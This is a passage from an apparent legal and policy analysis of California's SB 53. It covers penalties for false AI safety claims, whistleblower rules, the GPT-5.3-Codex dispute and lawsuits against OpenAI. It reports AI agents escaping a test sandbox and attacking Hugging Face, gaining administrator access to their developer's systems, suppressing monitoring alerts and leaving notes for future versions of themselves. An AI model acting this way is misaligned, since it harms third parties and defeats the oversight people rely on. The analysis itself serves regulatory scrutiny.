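A small fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini report an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, and late pickups there roughly doubled. They stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started seeing lateness as a service they could buy rather than a wrong to the teachers.

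A developer that gains $200 million from a false safety statement could see a $1 million fine as a price, as parents seem to have done when daycare centers fined them for late pickups. The comparison is not exact, because a court that penalizes a false safety statement also publicly finds that the company misled people, and the parents faced no such finding. But a developer that quickly settles and pays without admitting fault would avoid much of the embarrassment, and other companies would then know how much a false claim costs.

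### The case for a low maximum

Supporters of low maximums can fairly say that the science is too young for billion-dollar penalties. Auditors will sometimes judge a true claim false. At the error rate in the running example, a $1.2 billion penalty would cost an honest developer an average of $15 million per claim, compared with $12,500 at SB 53's maximum. Companies facing that risk may publish as little as they can. Modest fines also let courts work out what "materially" and "reasonable" mean in cases that don't threaten a company's survival. And developers that lie can also face injunctions, disgorgement and securities suits under other laws.

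A higher maximum would still allow smaller fines, and because of the good-faith exception, it would matter mainly to developers that lied or were careless about the truth. If a deliberate lie brings in $200 million and has a 20% chance of being detected, the fine would have to be $1 billion to offset the expected gain, which is 1,000 times the $1 million maximum. The other laws only partly fill that gap, since they depend on counting readers, tracing profits or finding investors who lost money.

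A low maximum penalty is a poor way to address the real risk of punishing honest developers, because it protects liars just as well. Better audits, a right to contest findings and different maximums for different states of mind would protect honest developers more precisely. California's July 2025 draft graded its penalties by state of mind, and a revised SB 53 could keep $1 million as the maximum for a careless claim while setting a much higher one for a deliberate lie.

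The maximum penalty for a deliberate lie should be a share of turnover or a multiple of the gain, whichever is higher. The multiple has to account for the chance of detection, so if the state expects to catch one lie in five, it should be at least five. The statute should also define a violation as one false claim about one model and one threshold, however many documents repeat it or people read it. That would reduce the number of violations in some cases, but with a maximum based on the gain, the state would no longer need 200 violations to make one lie unprofitable.

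## Detecting and proving a false statement: the first cases

Penalties can deter false claims only if someone can discover them, and without mandatory audits, California's Attorney General has to learn of them through employees, outsiders or accidents. In SB 53's first year, OpenAI faced two public accusations that it had broken its safety promises. A watchdog group made the first in February 2026 after reading the company's own documents. The state made the second in November, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company.

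### How a lie comes out without an audit

An employee can expose a lie that left no trace outside the company, for instance by reporting that the safety team disagreed with a published conclusion. Outside researchers can test a released model and find an ability that the developer denied, but they can't test a model the developer keeps to itself. Anyone can compare a system card with the developer's framework in an afternoon, though this finds only contradictions that the developer has published. An accident may show that a promised safeguard did not exist, but usually too late to help the victim. Officials can use a subpoena to order a company to hand over almost any record, but they rarely issue one until a tip, a test or an accident has made them suspicious.

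Suppose that employees, researchers, readers and accidents each have a 5% chance of exposing a particular lie. If these chances are independent, the lie has about a 19% chance of being exposed, close to the 20% in the running example. But a developer can reduce several of these chances at once. If it never releases the model, publishes only vague documents and frightens its staff into silence, only the 5% chance of exposure by an accident remains. The minimum penalty for a lie worth $200 million then rises from about $1.1 billion to $4 billion.

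### SB 53's whistleblower rules

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and may not use a contract or policy to stop them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suspects a false threshold claim can rely on the first ground and need not show that the model is dangerous.

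An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show only that their report contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large frontier developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

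Critics think California's AI whistleblower protections cover too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who prepares models for testing might notice that the safety team has unknowingly received a weaker version than the one customers will get. That engineer may not count as a covered employee, because assessing risk is someone else's job.

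"Illusion" is too strong a word here, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, and a materially false safety claim violates SB 53. The engineer would have much less protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. An outside tester working as a contractor may have none under either law, and neither law protects someone who goes to a journalist instead of an official.

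Employees can also stay quiet for reasons that a ban on retaliation does not address, such as loyalty, valuable shares or uncertainty about whether a colleague's judgement was wrong. In its November lawsuit, California accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Informal pressure is harder to prove than a written policy because the best witnesses are the employees who felt it.

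### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "High", the level below Critical, for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required.

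According to Nolan, the framework requires a model with High cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, it had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It based this view on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy, and on the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admitted it had no definitive way to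 measure long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The dispute involves two possible violations, breaking the framework and falsely claiming to have followed it. The good-faith exception covers only the second. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI would have broken its own rules even if it had sincerely read them another way. Its public statement that it was "confident in our compliance" could still qualify for the exception if OpenAI's reading was reasonable.

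If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on the threshold claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The benchmark results are relevant, but a model can do well on hour-long tasks and still fail at ones that take weeks. The state would have to show that the proxy tests were a poor basis for that claim or that OpenAI's experts did not believe it.

Records from before the release would probably do more to settle the dispute than any argument about wording, but The Midas Project had no power to demand them. If OpenAI's staff had written in 2025 that the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, the company could show that it had not invented the condition to suit this release. If they had written that every High model needed the safeguards, the safety report's explanation would look like an excuse.

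OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute by changing its framework. SB 53 lets a large developer do this as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

Outsiders noticed this alleged violation within days by comparing two public documents, but proving it is harder. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. When the state sued OpenAI nine months later, coverage by KPBS and other outlets did not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

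The state may also run out of time to sue. SB 53 sets no deadline for a penalty suit, and California's general limit for suits over statutory penalties is one year. If a court applied that limit and counted from the day of release, the state would have until early February 2027 to seek a penalty. A one-year limit would be a serious problem for threshold claims in general, because evidence that a claim was false may take more than a year to emerge.

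### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in what it believed was an isolated environment. Hundreds of agents running on these models escaped onto the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

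State officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
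- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The breach caused no known deaths or injuries, and far less than the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. A state could try to use the fourth category, but it would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI as well as escaped, and that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would answer that it was testing the models' hacking ability and had asked them to hack.

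Another weakness of the reporting rule is that the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor its agents will have fewer incidents to report. Hugging Face, as a technology company, could recognize an attack and trace it, but a library or a small charity might never have noticed one.

The rule on reporting incidents is separate from the rule on false statements. Suppose a developer had announced that its most dangerous models could not reach the internet during tests, when it knew they could. The announcement might be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether or not the resulting break-in was serious enough to report.

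State Senator Scott Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047, according to Pho. That bill would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about certain safety incidents, including a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to prove the increase in risk, but not a death or an injury.

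### The amendments OpenAI proposed

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes it as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI made three main proposals:

- The law should apply to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation.
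- Developers should have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents.
- Developers should have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around internal controls.

The monitoring duty would be the most useful change for detecting false statements. Developers could no longer avoid reporting problems by not looking for them, and investigators could compare the resulting logs with the developers' public assurances.

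However, OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The table applies this definition to several incidents that California and a group of non-profit organisations have described in lawsuits. The non-profits' list is in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

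| Alleged incident | Would OpenAI's definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes |
| An agent gains unauthorized access to an Australian government health database | Yes |
| A model gets around a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote count data | Unclear, since the data may not be confidential |
| A model sends a false report to the Philadelphia police | Probably not, because it did not have to break into anything |
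| Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems | No, because OpenAI is not a third party |

The last omission is the most serious because agents that take over their developer's own systems may be able to switch off the monitoring that everyone else relies on, and no outside victim will complain. A better definition would include any unauthorized access, whoever owns the system.

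The proposals also would not require audits or make developers say whether a model has reached a threshold. They would help the state learn about escaped agents but do little to expose a false claim about a model that has not escaped.

### What California says was misleading

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General alleges that the company repeatedly gave its users and the public misleading assurances that it developed its models safely. The left-hand column lists these assurances as the state paraphrases them.

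| What OpenAI allegedly said | What the state says happened | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, then learned of the attack from the victim | Monitoring logs, and alerts that nobody followed up |
| It tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them | The test environment was flawed and agents got out | Design reviews and reports of earlier escapes |
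| It ran experiments under strict control and with constant oversight | It deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and lacked proper oversight | Staff schedules and instructions for the tests |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies | The policies, and records of exceptions to them |

The exact wording of OpenAI's statements will matter. A company could defend almost anything as "appropriate safeguards", but a few hours without monitoring could disprove a claim of "constant oversight". The dates of the statements matter too, since a company can describe its monitoring accurately in January and let it lapse by June.

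The state has also cited OpenAI's later publications. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI said in early October it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These admissions support the claim that monitoring was weak, but the state will need documents from before the breach to show what OpenAI knew when it made its earlier assurances.

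### Two claims, neither of them under SB 53

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials sue to stop a public nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53, though SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a violation of it would also be an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But neither KPBS nor the Associated Press mentions SB 53 in its report on the suit, and the state is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation.

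The facts seem to fit SB 53 in at least one respect, since the law penalizes large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. According to an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. The state does not explain its choice of law in any of this coverage. The closest thing to an explanation is an August Politico report, relayed by Constantin, that the breach fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

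A violation of the Unfair Competition Law is easier to prove in one respect, because the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public but not that the company meant to deceive them. The law also has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception, so a sincere and reasonable assurance could violate the law if it was likely to mislead people.

OpenAI could argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects its statements because it was explaining how it runs its research, not advertising a product. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the statements were commercial speech, so the Unfair Competition Law could apply to them. OpenAI's assurances about testing look comparable, at least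 where it made them to customers.

The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could do damage to companies, public bodies and people online that outweighs its value to society. If a judge agreed, the state could win an order changing how OpenAI tests its models even if every assurance were true.

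The state may have to show that OpenAI understood the danger. In a 2017 lead paint case, a California appeals court based nuisance liability on the manufacturers' knowledge that the paint was hazardous when they promoted it for homes. The word "knowingly" is prominent in the California Attorney General's announcement of the OpenAI suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). As evidence of this knowledge, the state points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

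OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the breach to understand and address the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The Associated Press reports that the effort included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards.

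The point about other developers is a fair answer to the nuisance claim, since a court may hesitate to call one company's testing unreasonable if all its competitors have had similar failures. It is a weaker answer to the claim about misleading statements, because if OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was misleading regardless of what happened at Anthropic or Meta.

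### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI gave the state the complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Without an investigation, the public might not have learned the figure.

The gap does not prove that OpenAI lied. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these 80 cases and that they have not been separately confirmed as cyberattacks. "Lost control" could describe an agent that broke into a government database or one that briefly opened a website it should not have. The non-profits refer to reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events, which suggests that any total depends heavily on the definition.

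To use the gap as evidence of a misleading statement, the state would need to know when OpenAI learned of each incident and what it was telling the public at the time. Suppose a company publishes a list of 20 incidents in August, calls it complete, and finds 60 more in October. The list was wrong, but the company may have been honest. If it had already known about all 80 in August, calling the list complete would have been a lie. If it had described the 20 as examples, the list might be accurate but could still mislead readers about how common the problem was.

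### What a subpoena can and cannot do

California began its formal investigation before it sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and that his office says the company has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents. In the complaint, the state says it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

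A company can answer a subpoena narrowly, and the state must then ask a judge to enforce it, which takes time. The state has stronger tools in a lawsuit, where it can demand documents through the court, question employees under oath and ask a judge to punish a refusal. An investor suing for securities fraud must set out strong evidence of intent before using these tools, but California could plead "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the facts are true but does not yet have full proof.

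An auditor would have had a right to see the monitoring records before anything went wrong, whereas the state had to wait for a break-in, ask for documents and then sue.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| 4 August | A group of state attorneys general writes to OpenAI asking for records |
| September | California opens a formal investigation and issues a subpoena |
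| 12 November | Four non-profits sue OpenAI and four other developers |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

California sued less than four months after the disclosure, which is quick for litigation of this size, but the breach was unusually easy to notice. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The non-profits cite news reports from 23 September, about three months later, for what appears to be the same episode.

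No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". His office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so employees may still add to the evidence.

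### Other investigations

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wants similar records. In its letter of 4 August (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026), the coalition asked for all materials about earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, their use of exposed login details, and notes that a model had apparently left for future versions of itself. Several of the requests quote phrases that seem to come from OpenAI's account of the incident. Investigators can thus use a public disclosure to work out which internal documents to ask for, even when it leaves out most of the facts.

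The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, is also investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters in September. The commission can demand documents from companies anywhere in the country, so it could compare what several developers knew about the same kind of failure.

The four non-profits, which include Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can ask for an injunction under that law but cannot collect civil penalties. They must also show that the conduct cost them money or property, which is difficult for people who were only put at risk. California's Supreme Court made this easier for some organisations in 2023, when it held that staff time spent responding to an unlawful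 practice can count as a loss. If the non-profits meet that test and their suit survives, they could demand internal records from all five developers, including some that no state has investigated.

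## Preventing silence, vagueness and avoidance of testing

The accusations against OpenAI began with the company's statements about its safeguards. A developer more wary of legal risk could have given its accusers much less evidence without lying, by saying nothing about whether its model had reached a threshold, making statements too vague to disprove, or not running a test that might produce an unfavorable result.

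In theory, silence should count against a developer. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if buyers know a seller has some piece of information and could prove it, they will treat silence as bad news. Sellers with good news then disclose it, which makes silence look worse, until every seller except the one with the worst news has a reason to disclose. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this argument fails if buyers can't tell whether the seller has the information. A developer that says nothing about CB-2 may be hiding an alarming result, or it may never have run the test. As long as readers can't tell which, a developer with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

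Vague claims are harder to prove false. In the running example, a developer that lies about a threshold expects to lose $200 million. Suppose it says "we consider the risk acceptable" instead, and auditors can prove only 10% of such statements false, compared with 80% of plain lies. Its expected loss falls to $25 million, though many customers will react similarly to the two statements.

Regulated organizations can also disclose less by defining terms narrowly. After a 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI, according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues. A developer could similarly call an alarming experiment "research" and leave it out of the risk assessments that SB 53 requires it to summarize.

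### What it costs to know

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is above a threshold. A thorough test costs $5 million and always gives the right answer. If the model is above the threshold, the developer must report this and bear $200 million in delays and safeguards. The expected cost of testing is therefore $65 million, which is $5 million for the test plus 30% of $200 million.

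The developer could instead skip the test and say truthfully that it has not assessed the model against the threshold. If the dangerous ability exists, outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it, and the developer then bears the same $200 million. The average cost is only $6 million, so skipping the test saves the developer $59 million.

A duty to test can deter a developer from avoiding the test if the penalty for skipping it is large enough. A missing test is easier to prove than a wrong conclusion, so suppose the state has a 50% chance of catching a developer that skips the test. The penalty must then be at least $118 million, far less than the $1 billion needed to deter a lie. At SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer would still gain by skipping the test.

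The law must also say how good the test has to be, because a developer required only to run "a test" will choose a cheap one. A cheap test might cost $1 million and find the ability only one time in five. Its average total cost to the developer, including the risk that outsiders later find what it missed, is about $18 million, compared with $65 million for the thorough test.

Penalties for lying can make developers less willing to test. If the maximum penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%, lying about a bad result has an expected cost of $200,000. For a developer that would lie, a 30% chance of a bad result therefore adds $60,000 to the expected cost of testing. If the state raises the penalty to $1 billion, that figure rises to $60 million. If a legislature raises the penalty without also requiring tests, developers may avoid testing so that they have no bad results to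 lie about.

These figures overstate the temptation for some companies to avoid testing. A developer may want to know what its model can do in order to avoid an accident, reassure customers or sell the ability to defenders. But the developers least interested in safety also have the fewest reasons to test voluntarily.

### Why companies avoid investigating themselves

American environmental regulators faced this problem in the 1990s. The brewer Coors investigated its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. It told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found by itself. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model of why companies don't look for their own violations. An investigation creates documents and witnesses, which make it easier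 for a regulator to discover any violations the company doesn't fix.

Suppose a factory's pollution does $100 million of harm. The regulator has a 30% chance of detecting it if the company has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at $333 million so that a company that knows about the pollution faces an expected fine equal to the full harm (30% of $333 million is $100 million). A company that hasn't investigated faces an expected fine of only $50 million. If the investigation costs $10 million and the clean-up $60 million, doing both would leave society $30 million better off. But the company would spend $70 million to avoid an expected fine of $50 million, so it does neither.

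An investigation may also uncover pollution that would cost more to fix than the harm it does. If the clean-up would cost $120 million, the company leaves the pollution alone, and its expected fine doubles from $50 million to $100 million because it investigated. Companies had complained mainly about this increase in expected fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that removing the increase would not be enough, because companies would still undervalue finding the problems that are worth fixing.

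Their ideal solution is a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. In the example, the regulator would charge $333 million after an investigation and $667 million without one, so that the expected fine is $100 million either way. But a regulator usually can't see how hard a company looked, so the paper analyses three substitutes:

- **How the regulator found the violation.** Companies that investigate are more often caught through their own documents. In the paper's example, 70% of detected violations at these companies involve a revealing document, compared with 20% at the others. The regulator charges eight times the harm when it finds the violation without a document, and much less when it finds one. (The text puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but the figures balance only at one and a third times.)
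- **Whether the company disclosed it.** A company that reports a violation pays a fine equal to the harm, and one that conceals it pays more if the regulator finds out.
- **Whether the company would have fixed it.** The regulator adds an extra fine for any harm that the company would have found worth fixing if it had looked.

A discount for violations found through a company's own documents would be dangerous for threshold claims. The best evidence that a company lied is often an internal memo that contradicts its public statement, and the discount would lower the company's fine because of that memo. The discount makes sense only for developers that failed to notice a danger.

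The extra fine for ignorance fits better. Criminal law usually punishes people more for what they knew, whereas this rule punishes a company for not knowing something it could have discovered and would have acted on. SB 53's good-faith exception already works slightly in this direction, because it doesn't protect unreasonable beliefs. But to set the extra fine accurately, a regulator would have to know which safeguards the developer would have adopted and what they would have cost.

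### Does SB 53 discourage warnings?

SB 53's ban on false statements may encourage silence. Some critics argue that a company's safest response is to avoid discussing catastrophic risk wherever it can, especially in interviews and blog posts. The state can't fine a developer for declining an interview. The critics worry most about people whose honest views differ from prevailing opinion, since a court might find those views unreasonable.

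Supporters reply that this would be a serious problem if the ban were the law's only provision. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments, so they have to say something about catastrophic risk, and a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods should make what they say more reliable. Companies also had commercial reasons to avoid the subject before the law. Critics answer that the law can still strengthen those reasons, and that mandatory reports don't stop companies from avoiding the subject in places like podcasts.

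The reply is persuasive for system cards but weak for voluntary remarks. Even for system cards, its strength depends on how much detail the law requires. SB 53, for example, lets a developer summarize its results without saying whether the model has reached a threshold. The chilling effect on large developers is probably modest while the maximum fine is $1 million. It would grow if legislators raised the penalty enough to deter lies, so a larger penalty should come with clearer protection for candid warnings.

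Prominent developers still disclosed safety information in the law's first year. OpenAI volunteered that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and Anthropic published its model's score on the AI research test and the score it would treat as alarming. These examples can't show what either company chose to leave out, and it is unclear whether safety documents in general became more or less specific after January 2026. A useful study would compare each developer's documents before and after that date, counting named tests, numerical thresholds and yes-or-no conclusions. It would also have to account for the models becoming more dangerous over the same period, which gave developers more to report and more to redact.

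### Making developers answer

No single rule prevents all three kinds of avoidance, and developers can get around each one if it stands alone.

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A standard form asking whether the model has reached each threshold | Silence and vague answers | Answer "not known" every time |
| A duty to run specified tests | Deliberate ignorance | Run them badly |
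| A duty to correct claims that prove wrong | Silence after new evidence | Stop testing once the model is on sale |
| A safe harbour for good-faith disclosures | Fear of speaking candidly | Disclose a problem only to gain protection |
| Lower penalties for prompt confession | Hiding past mistakes | Confess only to trivial ones |

A standard form should offer "not known" as an answer, because a developer with real doubts would otherwise have to claim a certainty it doesn't have. The duty to test keeps developers from using this answer to avoid finding out. A developer that answers "not known" should have to list the tests it ran and explain why they were inconclusive. It should also have to apply the safeguards it would use above the threshold, as Anthropic does for CB-1, so that it gains nothing from remaining unsure.

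A duty to correct also gives a developer a reason not to test its model again after release, because it must announce any later discovery that the model is above the threshold. The law could require the developer to repeat its main tests every six months, or whenever outsiders publish a better way of drawing out the ability.

Guha and colleagues report that disclosure works best when readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. Food labels often go unverified. US regulators stopped randomly sampling foods decades ago, so the accuracy of roughly 500,000 labels depended largely on the industry. A form with a box for every threshold could have the same problem if nobody checks the answers. Guha and colleagues also warn that heavy paperwork for each release would slow updates, including fixes, so a minor update might need only a short statement of what changed.

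### Safe harbours and leniency

Kolt and colleagues recognize that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They propose safe harbours, modelled on environmental and financial regulation, that would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. They combine these with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so a developer could disclose a near miss without incurring liability but could be sanctioned for inventing a test result.

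They also propose that a developer worried about its reputation could share some reports with competitors and outside experts anonymously, while the government would know who sent them. A developer worried about trade secrets could give details of its training methods only to the government. For voluntary schemes, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. This would also help with developers that couldn't afford a large fine, because they would already have paid the money.

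A safe harbour for threshold claims should cover the disclosure but not all the evidence behind it. The state shouldn't penalize a developer for reporting that its model may be above a threshold, but investigators should still be able to use the test records to prove that the developer told its customers the opposite.

By August 2001, 25 US states had given companies a legal privilege that kept their environmental self-audits out of court, and 20 of these also offered some form of immunity, according to a list reproduced in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004). The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed such laws and threatened to withdraw regulatory authority from states that passed them. A similar privilege for AI safety tests would probably encourage testing, but it would also hide most of the evidence that could expose a false claim.

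The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy offers companies lower fines instead of secrecy. The agency divides a fine into the money the company saved by breaking the rule and an extra amount for the seriousness of the offence. It waives the extra amount if the company found the violation through systematic self-auditing and meets several other conditions. Under the 2000 version, the company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, before the government or an outside plaintiff prompts it to, and normally correct the problem within 60 days. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation in some other way gets a 75% reduction in the extra amount. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or could cause serious harm.

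This formula might be too strict for threshold claims. Suppose a developer carelessly claimed that its model was below a threshold and later discovers the mistake. If it keeps quiet, it has a 20% chance of paying $1 billion, or $200 million on average. If it confesses, the state waives $800 million but still takes back the $200 million gain. Confessing therefore costs as much as keeping quiet, even before adding the cost of the safeguards the model now needs. For unintentional mistakes, the state could let the developer keep part of the gain. It shouldn't do this for deliberate lies, because a developer could then lie, collect the profits and confess when an audit seemed likely.

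### What the EPA's offer achieved

The EPA pointed to the number of confessions as proof of success. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations confessed in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with those the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the confessed violations and 17% of the others. In one set of 600 violations that the agency publicized, 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

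A missing report can be serious if firefighters need it to know what is in a building. But the fines the EPA would have charged before any discount were also lower in the Audit Policy cases, which suggests that most of the confessed violations were minor. This doesn't prove that companies were hiding worse ones, because the policy excluded the most harmful violations and inspectors may pay less attention to paperwork. Still, an AI regulator that offered similar terms should expect companies to report late forms and mislabelled test scores long before any of them confesses to a false threshold claim.

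Confessing to violations can still be a sign that a company is policing itself. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that confessed with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, including 688 that had confessed. They tracked changes for up to five years afterwards.

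| Change after confessing, relative to similar facilities that did not confess | All facilities | Clean recent record | Poor recent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as from ruptured tanks | Down 20% | Down 23% | No significant change |
| Government inspections | Down 17% | Down 23% | No significant change |

Facilities with clean records had fewer accidents after reporting their own violations, and inspectors visited them less often. Facilities with poor records also reported violations but didn't measurably improve, and inspectors kept watching them. The published version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), likewise found that facilities that reported their own violations improved their compliance and that regulators shifted their attention to other facilities.

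Facilities chose whether to confess, so the comparison can't rule out that a new manager who cared about safety caused both the confession and the improvement. The figures on toxic releases also came from the facilities' own reports. But if companies had confessed only to get rid of inspectors, fewer accidents afterwards would be surprising.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with a history of poor compliance were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. For AI, this suggests that a developer with several years of accurate claims might earn fewer random audits by admitting a mistake, but one that has already misled the state should not.

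The threat of enforcement may also make companies confess. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to use the Audit Policy if regulators had recently scrutinized them. Other research on the policy found no such effect. If scrutiny does matter, a leniency scheme would attract few confessions in a state that never investigates companies.

### What a state can make a company say

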